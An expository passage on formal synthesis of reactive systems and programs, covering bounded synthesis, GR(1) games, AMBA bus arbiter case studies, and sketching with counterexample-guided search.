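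In *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues analyze the difficulty of this search separately from the two translations. They start with a specification that is already a deterministic Büchi automaton and ask whether any machine with at most k states satisfies it. This problem is NP-complete, and they conclude that "one cannot expect to do better than brute-force search". Without the limit on states, the problem takes only quadratic time. The size of the output therefore cannot explain the difficulty, because the problem is harder when the machine has to be small.

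The comparison also assumes both methods start from the same formula. Finkbeiner and Jacobs, in *Lazy Synthesis*, point out that people who verify a system usually check a few safety-critical properties, whereas a specification for synthesis has to describe everything relevant. The arbiter's specification, for example, grew from three rules to seven just to exclude pointless grants. Each additional rule can multiply the size of the automaton, so in practice synthesis has both the worse growth rate and the longer input.

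Synthesis tools also don't always match hand design on ordinary problems. Finkbeiner and Jacobs describe an earlier project that synthesized a controller for AMBA, a standard bus for communication inside chips. The result was about 100 times larger than the handwritten code. It also grew exponentially with the number of devices competing for the bus, while the handwritten code stayed almost the same size.

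Vardi also answers the critics by arguing that worst-case analysis is pessimistic. Model checkers routinely solve PSPACE-complete problems, and other logic tools succeed on problems whose worst case is far beyond doubly exponential. The competition results support this for moderately sized problems. Besides complexity, Kupferman (2012), in *Recent challenges and ideas in temporal synthesis*, blames industry's slow adoption on the lack of good methods for synthesizing a system in parts and on synthesized systems that satisfy their specifications in peculiar ways.

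### Bounded synthesis

If many useful controllers are small, an algorithm can look for small ones first. *Bounded Synthesis* (2007) introduced a method that fixes the number of states in advance, searches for a correct machine of that size, and increases the number if there is none.

The method avoids the second exponent by using the same automaton as a model checker, a nondeterministic one that accepts runs violating the specification. For the arbiter, this automaton monitors the run and starts a new branch when a request goes unanswered. A machine is correct if no branch can visit the accepting states infinitely often.

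To guarantee this, the solver gives a number to every reachable pair of a machine state and an automaton state. The number may never fall from one step to the next, and it must rise whenever the automaton enters a trouble state. If a loop contained a trouble state, the number would have to rise around the loop and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Suitable numbers exist for every correct machine, because each pair's number can be the largest count of trouble states on any path leading to it.

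The two-state arbiter from the first section grants client 1 in state A and client 2 in state B, and changes state when the other client asks. It has four reachable pairs:

| Arbiter | Automaton | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | watching | 0 |
| B | watching | 0 |
| B | client 2 is waiting | 1 |
| A | client 1 is waiting | 1 |

Both waiting branches end at the next grant, so no number has to exceed 1. A one-state arbiter has no valid numbering. If both clients ask at every step, it gives the same grants every time, so it either grants both at once, which is forbidden, or leaves some client waiting forever. If a client waits forever, its pair leads back to itself, and the pair's number would have to be larger than itself.

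Finkbeiner and Klein describe how to turn the search into one large logical formula, so the solver doesn't have to try the machines one by one. The formula's unknowns are the machine's next states and outputs, which pairs are reachable, and their numbers. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying such a formula, then either finds a solution or proves that none exists. For the arbiter, it would report that no one-state machine works and return a two-state machine. It also returns the numbers, which amount to a proof of correctness that another program can check pair by pair.

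This makes bounded synthesis a form of generate-and-check, with the check built into the search. The computation required depends on the size of the solution and does not always reach the theoretical maximum, but it can still be large because the automaton may be exponentially larger than the specification and a SAT solver may take exponential time.

If a specification is unrealizable, the limit may have to rise to a doubly exponential number of states before the search can stop. A tool can avoid this by searching for an environment strategy at the same time. For any LTL specification, either the system or the environment has a winning finite-state machine, so one of the two searches must eventually succeed.

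Finkbeiner and Jacobs reduce the work by adding constraints only when they need them. A solver generates a small machine, a model checker checks it for errors, and each error becomes a new constraint that rules out similar candidates. When they tested this on the AMBA bus, the number of controller states grew only linearly with the number of devices.

However, part of the improvement came from manual work. Finkbeiner and Jacobs noticed that the AMBA standard determines much of the controller's behaviour, so they modelled that part themselves and synthesized only the policy for choosing the next device. They also added a helper signal to show when an access had finished. Their result does not show how much the algorithm would have saved on its own.

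### Where no algorithm can exist

So far the controller has been a single machine that sees every input. Now suppose two processes share the arbiter's job. Process 1 sees only R1 and controls G1, process 2 sees only R2 and controls G2, and they cannot communicate. They can meet the specification by taking turns, with process 1 granting only at odd steps and process 2 only at even steps. They can also obey the rules against pointless grants, because each process knows whether its own client is waiting.

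No algorithm can decide in general whether such a pair of processes exists. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990 by reducing the halting problem to distributed synthesis. In outline, the environment can signal each process at any time to start writing out the run of a given Turing machine. If both start together, the specification requires their outputs to agree. If one is a single configuration ahead, its configuration must be the correct successor of the other's. Neither process can observe when the other started, so neither can safely write anything except the true run. If the specification also requires the run to halt, it is realizable exactly when the Turing machine halts.

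Whether distributed synthesis is decidable depends on what each process knows. Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis*, attribute undecidability to an information fork, a pair of processes that each may know something about the system's state that the other doesn't. Synthesis is decidable for architectures without a fork, including pipelines, in which each process passes information to the next. Finkbeiner shows that synthesis for a two-way ring is decidable with four system processes but undecidable with five. Even in the decidable cases, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time as the number of processes grows.

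An undecidable problem can still have solutions that a program can find. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler note that one can list all possible combinations of processes and model-check each one, which eventually finds a solution if one exists and otherwise runs forever. A process with k states has around 2^(k²) possible transition relations, so the list soon becomes too long to check. *Bounded Synthesis* replaces the list with a SAT problem for each size limit and works for any arrangement of processes, but it may also run forever.

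A person can also avoid the problem by dividing up the specification. Finkbeiner and Schewe ask the designer to write a separate guarantee for each process, such as that it uses the resource only when it has permission and keeps giving it back. An algorithm can then check whether the guarantees together imply the original specification, and whether each process can meet its guarantee whatever the other processes do. If both checks succeed, the algorithm can synthesize the processes one at a time.

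Suitable promises exist for every realizable specification, but the proof derives them from a full description of a finished implementation, so it does not help a designer who does not have one. No program can always find the promises or report that none exist, because such a program would solve the undecidable problem. This method makes synthesis possible by leaving the hardest step, finding the promises, to the person who writes the specification.

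Synthesis is also undecidable in general if one design has to work for any number of processes. Post hoc verification has the same limitation, because no algorithm can check every given process for all possible numbers of copies.

The same difficulty arises when the unknown quantity is a number in the surroundings. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, consider a robot that must keep visiting a loading zone at one end of a track and an unloading zone at the other. At each step it can stay or move one place left or right, and wind may push it one place in either direction. The specification assumes that the wind doesn't always blow from the same side. A single controller must work for tracks of every length. A track of any particular length has finitely many positions, so synthesis for that length is decidable, but Maderbacher and Bloem prove that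 finding one program for all values of such a parameter is undecidable in general.

Their tool first synthesizes controllers for a few small parameter values. It compares these programs, replaces the parts that differ with expressions containing the parameters, and builds a candidate proof for the general program. The proof consists of an invariant, which describes the states the program can reach, and a ranking function, which measures progress towards each goal. If the proof fails for some value, the tool adds that value to its examples and tries again. For the robot, the resulting program stores which end the robot is heading for and moves it towards that end unless the wind would carry it off the track.

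The program does not get larger as the track gets longer, and the tool did much better on problems with parameters than earlier methods for infinite-state systems. But the loop may run forever, because no algorithm can always find a program and a proof that fit together, even though the loop can always decide whether a candidate pair fits. Verifying an existing program with unbounded numbers is also undecidable in general, unless somebody supplies the proof.

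## GR(1), a restricted specification language with cheaper synthesis

The second exponent in the complexity of LTL synthesis comes from turning an arbitrary formula into a deterministic automaton. Designers can avoid that step by writing the specification in a form that already describes a game. Several fragments of LTL have easier synthesis problems. One of the most popular is GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011), Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues describe the method in full and use it to build a bus arbiter for a commercial chip standard.

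### Three kinds of rule

A GR(1) specification contains assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. Each side has three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Which inputs can occur at the start | Which outputs the system may start with |
| Step by step | Which inputs can come next, given the current signals | Which outputs may come next, given the current signals and the next inputs |
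| Infinitely often | a₁, …, aₘ | g₁, …, gₙ |

The last row gives the system its long-term goal:

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ)

Each assumption a and guarantee g is a Boolean combination of signals with no temporal operators. If every assumption holds infinitely often, every guarantee must also hold infinitely often.

The two-client arbiter with the access signal a almost has this form already. Mutual exclusion and the ban on grants while a is off are step-by-step rules, and □◇a is the only assumption. But the response rule □(R1 → ◇G1) does not fit, because it has an "eventually" inside an implication. To get around this, the designer adds a monitor, an extra variable whose value depends only on what has happened so far. Let W1 be on when client 1 is still waiting from an earlier step. It starts off and obeys the step-by-step rule

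□(○W1 ↔ ((W1 ∨ R1) ∧ ¬G1))

The response rule then becomes □◇¬W1. If a request were never granted, W1 would stay on forever and this guarantee would fail. A second monitor, W2, does the same for client 2. The parity automaton for this arbiter had to track the clients' waiting order so it could combine both response rules into one acceptance condition. GR(1) keeps the two guarantees separate, so the monitors don't need to record the order.

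The initial and step-by-step rules define the legal moves of the game, and the first player to break one loses. Bloem and colleagues show why this matters with an example. The environment must keep a signal x on, and x must equal y infinitely often. The system controls y and must keep it equal to x while also switching it off infinitely often, which is impossible because x stays on. If the whole specification were a single implication from assumptions to guarantees, the system could still satisfy it by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks the system's own step-by-step rule, but it also stops x and y from ever being equal, so the environment's assumption fails and the implication holds. In the GR(1) game, setting y to the opposite of x is an illegal move, and the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable. A designer would much rather receive that report than a controller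 that satisfies the specification by making the environment's assumption fail.

### Solving the game

A solver found the winning region of the arbiter game by repeatedly deleting positions. A GR(1) solver nests three calculations of a similar kind. In a formula adapted from Ehlers and Khalimov (2024), in *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, the winning region W is

W = νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. force[(gⱼ ∧ Z) ∨ Y ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ X)]

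The expression force[S] stands for the set of positions from which the system can make the next step belong to S, whatever inputs the environment chooses. For a set marked ν, the solver starts with all positions and deletes some until nothing changes. For a set marked μ, it starts with no positions and adds some until nothing changes. The large ⋀ requires success for every guarantee j, and the large ⋁ lets the system rely on any one assumption i. The brackets contain the three kinds of step that the system may take while it is working on guarantee j:

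- gⱼ ∧ Z: the step fulfils the guarantee and ends at a position from which the system can still fulfil all the others;
- Y: the step ends closer to fulfilling the guarantee;
- ¬aᵢ ∧ X: assumption i does not hold at this step, so the system may wait.

A smaller version of the lift example used by Bloem and colleagues is enough to show how the algorithm runs. The lift has floors 1, 2 and 3, and a basement that it can enter from floor 1 but never leave. At each step the environment decides whether the doors are clear or blocked. If they are blocked, the lift stays where it is. If they are clear, it may stay or move one level. The assumption is that the doors are clear infinitely often. The guarantees are that the lift is at floor 1 infinitely often and at floor 3 infinitely often. A step counts towards a guarantee if the lift is at that guarantee's floor when the step starts.

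At first Z contains all four positions. The solver then builds a set Y for each guarantee:

| Pass | Y for floor 1 | Y for floor 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | no change | no change |

In the first pass for floor 1, only floor 1 qualifies. In the second pass, the solver adds floor 2. If the doors are clear, the lift can move down to floor 1, which is already in Y. If they are blocked, it stays at floor 2, which the third kind of step allows because the assumption does not hold at that moment. The lift could wait there forever only if the doors were never clear again, and in that case it would not be required to reach floor 1. The basement never qualifies, because the lift makes no progress there even when the doors are clear.

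Both sets contain floors 1, 2 and 3, so the solver deletes the basement from Z and repeats the calculation. The only new requirement is that the lift must not move from floor 1 to the basement, which it can avoid. The result is the same, so the solver stops. The specification is realizable if the lift starts at any of these three floors.

Two variations show why the algorithm needs its other loops. If the designer drops the assumption, the environment can block the doors forever. The set for floor 1 then contains only floor 1, the set for floor 3 contains only floor 3, and no position is in both. Suppose instead that the designer keeps the assumption but requires visits to the basement rather than floor 1. In the first round, the lift can reach the basement from everywhere, but it can reach floor 3 only from the floors and not from the basement, so the solver deletes the basement from Z.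 In the second round, a visit to the basement has to end at a position in Z, which is now impossible, so the solver deletes every remaining position, even though the system could have met either guarantee alone.

The solver also keeps the intermediate sets, because it builds the controller from them. A lift heading for floor 1 moves to a position that entered Y in an earlier pass whenever the doors are clear, and waits when they are blocked. After reaching floor 1, it heads for floor 3 in the same way, and then for floor 1 again. Besides the current signals, the controller only has to store the number, from 1 to n, of the guarantee it is working on.

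### What "polynomial" refers to

Each of the three nested loops may have to run about once per state. With m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, a simple implementation can therefore need on the order of mnN³ evaluations of force. Bloem and colleagues reduce this to O(mnN²) by starting many of the inner calculations from earlier results.

Each of these evaluations is a symbolic step, which handles a whole set of states at once. The solver stores a set as a binary decision diagram, a compressed graph that can represent a very large set in little memory if the set has a regular structure. The bound leaves out the time each step takes, which can be long if the diagrams grow large.

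The bound is polynomial in the number of states, N, but a state assigns a value to every variable, so N doubles with each Boolean variable added. Twenty Boolean variables give 1,048,576 states, and the square of that is about 1.1 trillion. Monitors are variables too, so the two that made the arbiter fit the GR(1) form multiply its state count by four. Synthesis time is therefore polynomial in the size of the game but singly exponential in the length of the specification, whereas LTL synthesis is doubly exponential. State explosion remains a problem, as it is in model checking.

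*Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (Firman, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) shows the difference with a specification of four short lines. A counter c ranges from 0 to 10,000 and starts at 10,000. It must rise by one at every step and be odd infinitely often. No system can do this, because the counter starts at its maximum and cannot rise. The standard algorithm deletes only two values of c in each round, so it takes about 5,000 rounds to reach this answer. Adding a zero to the upper limit would increase that to about 50,000 rounds.

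If the solver checks after each round whether it has deleted the starting position, it can stop after two rounds. But if the counter starts at 0 instead, the solver deletes the starting position only at the end, so this check doesn't let it stop early. Firman and colleagues collected several such heuristics, which can greatly reduce the running time on some specifications but don't change the worst case.

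### What the form leaves out

GR(1) cannot express strong fairness in general. A strong fairness condition (or Streett condition) has the form □◇p → □◇q, and a specification may need several of them. Suppose the arbiter's resource opens infinitely often only if the arbiter keeps knocking. With a signal k for knocking, the assumption is □◇k → □◇a, but GR(1) does not allow such an implication among its assumptions. The designer could assume □◇a instead, but then the proof would rest on a false assumption about the resource. Bloem and colleagues expect this limitation to matter little, because most reactive systems need strong fairness only when they use built-in synchronization such as semaphores.

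The form also excludes guarantees like ◇□p, which means that p eventually holds forever. Ehlers and Khalimov give the example of a robot that must eventually settle in a stable zone. A single such guarantee in a long specification makes the standard GR(1) algorithm inapplicable.

GR(1) also loses the automatic translation of formulas. An LTL tool accepts any formula and builds the automaton itself, while a GR(1) tool needs rules that are already in the right form or that come with a deterministic automaton. For the bus arbiter, Bloem and colleagues needed a rule that no new access may start until a burst of four transfers has finished. They encoded it as an automaton with six states: one for idling, four for counting the remaining transfers, and one for a violation. The state space of the game is the product of all these automata, so it can still grow exponentially, which the restricted form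 was supposed to prevent.

Tools can take over much of this work. A program can construct a deterministic monitor for any formula that refers only to the past. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) presents a specification language in which the user can name a pattern, such as "every p is followed by a q", and the tool adds the monitor. According to Maoz and Ringert, GR(1) can express most of the patterns in a well-known catalogue of LTL specifications by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues. This is good evidence that single rules usually fit GR(1), but weaker evidence that whole specifications do, since they may contain dozens of rules and every one must fit.

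GR(1) does not seem too hard for beginners. Firman and colleagues tested their heuristics on 78 GR(1) specifications that third-year undergraduates had written for six Lego robots in a project class, although this number does not show how many specifications captured what the students wanted.

Ehlers and Khalimov try to remove the boundary between GR(1) and the rest of LTL. Their method keeps the step-by-step rules as a symbolic game but allows any LTL formula as the long-term goal. It translates this formula into a parity automaton and then into a chain of simpler automata, from which it builds a nested fixed-point formula. For a GR(1) goal, the result is almost the same as the formula given above. The computationally intensive translation applies only to the long-term goal, which is often much shorter than the step-by-step rules that usually make up most of the specification.

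On 80 realizable specifications of lifts, bus arbiters and robots on a grid, a prototype beat Strix, the LTL tool, which tries to build an explicit automaton for the whole game. It was also roughly ten times as fast as a symbolic method that uses the parity automaton directly. On pure GR(1) problems it was about as fast as Slugs, a specialized GR(1) tool, excluding translation time. Translation can take up most of the running time, however. For a lift with 20 floors, it took 650 of the 670 seconds. The prototype decides only whether a controller exists. It does not yet produce one, which was by far the slower part in the bus arbiter study.

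### An arbiter for ARM's bus

AMBA, which Finkbeiner and Jacobs also used to test their method, is a bus standard from the chip designer ARM. Bloem and colleagues worked on its high-performance bus, which connects up to 16 masters (devices that start transfers, such as processor cores) with up to 16 devices that respond to them. Earlier work on synthesis had used toy examples, such as traffic lights and simple mutual exclusion.

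The arbiter for this bus has the same basic job as the one for two clients, but the bus adds several complications. A master can lock the bus for a burst of four transfers or of unspecified length. The responding device can delay a transfer by signalling that it is not ready. The bus is also pipelined, so one master can send data while another sends an address and others make requests. An access can start no earlier than two steps after the arbiter reads the request.

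The specification has four groups of assumptions and eleven of guarantees. One assumption is that the responding device is ready infinitely often. Another is that a master with a locked burst of unspecified length eventually withdraws its request, since otherwise it could keep the bus forever. Bloem and colleagues added a guarantee that the masters are treated fairly. ARM's standard doesn't require this, but without it the arbiter would not have to serve any master. They left out longer bursts and an optional feature that lets a responding device split a burst.

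Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Deciding that a controller exists took only a small part of this time. The tool spent most of it constructing the strategy, especially rearranging the decision diagrams to keep them small. Ten masters took less time than nine, and Bloem and colleagues could not explain why.

The circuits also grew quickly with the number of masters. With one master, the synthesized arbiter was about as large as a handwritten one, but with ten it was a hundred times larger, as mentioned earlier. A human designer sees that all the masters need nearly the same logic and reuses it, but the algorithm treats each new master as a set of additional variables. The synthesized arbiter serves the masters in rotation because the controller works through its guarantees one after another.

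Those extra gates would add to the cost of every chip. The circuit is also too complicated to modify easily by hand, so any change means editing the specification and running the tool again. Synthesis does remove the need to prove that the circuit obeys the rules. Bloem and colleagues still checked whether the rules were the right ones by connecting the arbiter to handwritten masters and responding devices, and it worked with them without problems.

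Writing those rules was hard. ARM's standard leaves many aspects of the arbiter undefined, so the team had long discussions about how someone building a device for the bus might read it, and which behaviour the arbiter should therefore allow. They also needed signals that are not in the standard, such as one that marks when the arbiter makes its decision. They point out that both problems also arise without synthesis. Someone who writes the arbiter by hand has to settle the same ambiguities, and someone who verifies a handwritten arbiter needs similar extra signals. If they are right, engineers would have to do much of the specification work anyway. That is plausible for the ambiguities, but someone who only wants to verify a few important properties does not have to resolve all of them.

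The finished specification was short, and Bloem and colleagues consider it much easier to read and change than a handwritten implementation. Their evidence is anecdotal: they showed a draft of their paper to ARM's helpdesk, whose staff had no experience with formal methods but very quickly found some errors in the specification. This suggests that engineers can review such a specification, but it also means that the specification still contained errors when the paper was drafted.

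Bloem and colleagues say that the synthesis tool helped them make the specification complete and consistent, and they doubt they would have managed without it. In their experience, mistakes show up at once, because the specification becomes unrealizable or the resulting system behaves absurdly, but the cause is hard to find. Finding it is a separate problem with its own debugging tools. A second group found that some mistakes went unnoticed for longer.

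### The same algorithm with a rewritten specification

Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, kept the synthesis tool and changed only its input. They added a signal from the standard that shows whether a transfer is idle, the first in a sequence or a later one. They also corrected when a master gives up its lock, based on information from ARM. Two of the earlier helper signals then became redundant, and they added a new one. Their specification has nine groups of assumptions and twelve of guarantees. In the 2013 journal version, they write that the first specification lacked important assumptions.

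The table compares the paper's specification with one from 2007. For the 2007 specification, it gives either the published figure or the figure from a rerun on the computer used for the paper, whichever is better.

| Masters | Time, 2007 specification | Time, rewritten | Gates, 2007 specification | Gates, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds | 1 second | 982 | 182 |
| 5 | 200 seconds | 53 seconds | 9,033 | 920 |
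| 10 | 5.2 hours | 10.5 minutes | 45,912 | 2,825 |
| 16 | failed | 1 hour | failed | 6,056 |

For ten masters, synthesis was about 30 times as fast and the circuit had about a sixteenth as many gates. Synthesis from the new specification also worked for 16 masters, the most that the standard allows. The speedup for ten masters drops to roughly ninefold when compared with the hour and a half that Bloem and colleagues later reported, and the two groups used different computers.

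Missing assumptions can help explain such a difference. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent, so without an assumption it has to prepare the arbiter for inputs that no real device would send. The new assumptions rule out some of these inputs. For example, they state that control signals hold their values while the responding device isn't ready, and that no transfer takes place when no master has a request. An arbiter built without these assumptions can be correct but much larger than necessary, so a designer who looks only for wrong behaviour would not notice the omission. But Godhal and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results do not separate the effect of the assumptions from that of the new signals.

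The longer specification took less effort to synthesize, so a specification's length is a poor guide to the effort required. That effort differed by more than a factor of ten between two descriptions of nearly the same arbiter, and the improvement came from people who studied both the bus and the tool. Godhal and colleagues suggest starting with a simplified design, such as one-bit data signals, and adding the full width once synthesis succeeds. They also recommend writing the rules in the order events happen and paying special attention to rules with "eventually", which were the most difficult and time-consuming to synthesize.

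Godhal and colleagues used the same approach for the other two main components of the bus, the master and the responding device. The master took 8 seconds to synthesize and came to 157 gates, and the responding device took 22 seconds and came to 214 gates. They expect the method to suit control logic but not designs that mostly process data.

Rewriting did not remove the growth. Between two and sixteen masters, the number of gates still rose by a factor of 33.

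### One component for any number of masters

Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, address this growth directly. They observe that adding one more master results in a very similar arbiter. Instead of one large arbiter, they synthesize a small component that serves a single master and connect as many copies as needed in a ring. The copies pass a token around, and only the copy that holds the token may grant the bus.

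The method relies on a theorem from post hoc verification. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved that certain properties of such rings hold for every ring size if they hold for a small ring. A synthesis tool can therefore look for a component that works in a small ring, and the theorem guarantees that it works in larger ones. The tool searches for this component with bounded synthesis rather than the GR(1) algorithm.

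The result is a component with 14 states that works for any number of ordinary masters. The steps to find it took less than 20 minutes in total. The whole arbiter's size now grows only linearly with the number of masters, and the synthesis time stays constant. But the arbiter reacts more slowly, because a component must wait for the token before granting a request, even if no other master is requesting the bus.

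Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov did much of the work by hand. They replaced the arbiter's global outputs with local ones and decided how to combine these, because the components of a ring can't read each other's signals. They also split the synthesis into three stages, first allowing only locked bursts of four transfers and then adding the other kinds of access. Without these stages, the tool had found no component after five hours.

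Master 0, which gets the bus when no master requests it, needed a separate specification. One of its original rules requires the arbiter to react immediately when there are no requests, which is impossible in a ring because the token may be elsewhere. The study weakened the rule so that the component reacts once the token arrives, and added an input that shows the component when no master has a request. Even then, the tool could not find a component for master 0 within two hours. It succeeded after about three hours on a version with shortened bursts, so the study does not include a complete arbiter for the bus as ARM defines it.

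## Program synthesis by search inside a sketch or grammar

The arbiters described so far run forever, but most programs take an input, compute a result and stop. The specification of such a program defines which results are acceptable for each input. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers x and y, the result m must satisfy

m ≥ x ∧ m ≥ y ∧ (m = x ∨ m = y)

Synthesizing programs like this is hard because the number of possible programs is usually huge or infinite, but the synthesis tool doesn't need automata or infinite games.

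### Programs extracted from proofs

The oldest approach, deductive synthesis, treats the specification as a theorem. Cordell Green showed in 1969 that an automatic theorem prover could produce simple programs this way, and Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger published a fuller framework in 1980. In the example, the theorem is that for all x and y there is an m that satisfies the formula above. The proof can split into two cases, with m = y if x ≤ y and m = x otherwise. The split becomes a conditional and the two values become its branches, which gives the program "if x ≤ y then y else x". A proof by induction similarly gives a recursive program.

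The proof that produces the program also shows that it is correct, so the program needs no separate check. But finding the proof requires axioms about every operation the program may use, and in Manna and Waldinger's framework a person chooses the proof steps.

A related method rewrites the specification into an efficient program through steps that preserve its meaning. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues describe their experience with StreamBit, an earlier system of this kind for programs such as ciphers. Programmers had to guide StreamBit with partial rewrite rules, and only one of its developers could write non-trivial ones. In their next system, programmers leave gaps in ordinary code, a search fills them, and a verifier rejects incorrect programs.

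### Sketches with holes

A sketch is a partial program with holes, written ??, that the tool must fill with constants. The specification is often a second program, slow but easy to understand, which the completed sketch must match on every input. Solar-Lezama (2012) explains in *Program sketching* that programmers often know the general form of a solution but find the low-level details difficult and error-prone.

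For example, a programmer may remember that there is a fast way to mark the lowest 0 bit of a word, and that it involves adding a constant, a negation and an AND. The sketch is then

NOT (x + ??) AND (x + ??)

and the specification is a loop that looks at the bits one at a time. In less than a second, the tool fills the holes with 0 and 1. The programmer can reuse the sketch to ask whether the same trick marks the lowest 1 bit. It does, with −1 and 0.

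A programmer can also use holes to choose between pieces of code. To swap x and y without a third variable, the programmer can write three steps that each store x XOR y in either x or y, depending on a hole. The tool fills the holes so that the steps change y, then x, then y again.

Most ways of filling a sketch are wrong, whereas a template is correct for every permitted filling. A sketch can easily have more than 2^300 fillings, so the tool can't check them one by one.

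### The counterexample loop

The sketching tool uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, usually shortened to CEGIS, which is a loop between a proposer and a verifier:

1. The proposer finds a filling that gives the right result on every stored input. If there is none, the sketch has no solution.
2. The verifier looks for any input on which this filling gives a wrong result.
3. If the verifier finds one, the tool stores that input and returns to the first step. Otherwise the filling is correct.

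The proposer and verifier can both be SAT solvers working on the same formula. The proposer fixes the inputs and solves for the holes, while the verifier fixes the holes and solves for an input. Finkbeiner and Jacobs used a similar loop for reactive systems.

Suppose that x is an 8-bit word and the program should clear its lowest set bit, so that 01101000 becomes 01100000. The sketch is x AND (x + c), with one unknown constant c between 0 and 255. Sums wrap around at 256. The proposer always picks the smallest constant that fits the stored inputs, and the verifier returns the smallest input that fails:

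| Proposed c | Counterexample x | Result | Correct result | Constants still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 128 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| 31 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| 63 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| 127 | 128 | 128 | 0 | 1 |
| 255 | none | | | |

Each of these inputs has a single set bit, so the correct result is 0. The AND gives 0 only if adding c switches that bit off, which happens exactly when c has the same bit set. Each counterexample therefore fixes one bit of c and halves the number of possible values for c. After eight counterexamples, only 255 is left. In 8-bit arithmetic, adding 255 is the same as subtracting 1, so the finished program is x AND (x − 1).

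There are 65,536 pairs of a constant and an input. If the proposer counts up through the constants and the verifier counts up through the inputs, the loop tests only 1,021 of these pairs, some of them more than once. The loop would finish in one round if the verifier returned 255 as its first counterexample, because that input must give 254 and c = 255 is the only constant that achieves this.

Each round uses a new input and rules out at least one filling, so the number of counterexamples can't exceed the number of inputs or the number of fillings, but both can be enormous. One of Solar-Lezama's sketches adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a blank table. His tool needed as many rounds as there were inputs to fill in the table, because each input gives information about only one entry.

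Solar-Lezama describes that sketch as contrived, and most others needed far fewer rounds. In tests on 30 problems, the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidate programs. His fitted line predicts only about 22 rounds for 2^300 candidates, although the fit is loose. His explanation is that a few inputs usually cover all the special cases. For instance, a program that removes an element from a doubly linked list can go wrong at the head, at the tail or when the list has only one element. If it handles these cases and an ordinary one, it is likely to be correct.

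Counterexamples are less useful for concurrent programs than for sequential ones. According to the University of Washington's *Program Synthesis* project overview, one ordinary input rules out about 90% of wrong candidates. A counterexample for a concurrent program is a schedule, the order in which the steps of its parallel parts ran. A schedule may contain steps that other candidates don't have, so it applies to only some candidates.

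### The verifier inside the loop

In the 8-bit example, the tool calls the verifier nine times to produce one program. The last call is an ordinary verification of the finished program, and the guarantee of correctness depends on it. If that program is too complex for the verifier, the loop can't return it as proved correct. This kind of synthesis therefore doesn't replace verification, but it saves the work of writing the details and repairing them after each failed check.

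Verification can take most of the synthesis time. Solar-Lezama and colleagues sketched one round of AES, a standard encryption method, as a series of lookups in four tables, and left all 32,768 bits of the tables blank. Over 655 iterations of the loop, the proposer ran for a total of 13 minutes and the verifier for 66 minutes. The last ten checks averaged 50 seconds each, compared with about 5 seconds for the earlier ones. The finished cipher was less than 10% slower than a hand-optimized version.

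The proposer took longer on most of their smaller problems. One was a fast program that counts the 1 bits in a 16-bit word. Its sketch repeats a line of the form

x = (x AND ??) + ((x shifted by ??) AND ??)

with new constants each time, and also leaves the number of repetitions open. This took 1,594 seconds, nearly all of them in the proposer. The programmers then added three facts: the number of repetitions, the shift amounts, and that the two masks (the constants after each AND) are equal. The time fell to 2.6 seconds, about nine tenths of which the verifier used. Human knowledge had removed almost all the work of searching, but only about half the work of checking.

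The guarantee for a synthesized program can't be stronger than the verifier's. Solar-Lezama's tool checks inputs only up to a chosen bound. For programs on fixed-size words, the check can cover every input, but for most of his integer problems it covered only values from 0 to 8. The resulting programs were also correct for larger values, but he could establish this only by examining them by hand.

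Some tools search for errors instead of proving a program correct. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) ran Cataclyst, a symbolic tool that synthesizes recursive programs. For each problem it solved, Cataclyst checked about 496 candidates on average, using a program that looks for counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. Cataclyst's developers had therefore used a theorem prover to verify its earlier results after synthesis, and found them all correct.

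### One more quantifier

Let correct(c, x) mean that the sketch gives an acceptable result on input x when c fills its holes. The two tasks then differ by one quantifier:

- verification, for a fixed c: ∀x correct(c, x)
- synthesis: ∃c ∀x correct(c, x)

Synthesis must determine whether some way of filling the holes in a sketch makes the program correct on all inputs, whereas verification checks a single given program. Solar-Lezama describes synthesis as a game in which one player fills the holes and an opponent then picks an input to try to make the program fail. Each player moves only once, unlike in the arbiter game, where the players take turns forever.

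The order of the quantifiers matters because ∀x ∃c correct(c, x) would allow a different constant for each input, which is much easier to satisfy. In the 8-bit example, half of all constants work for the input 1, and every constant works for the input 0.

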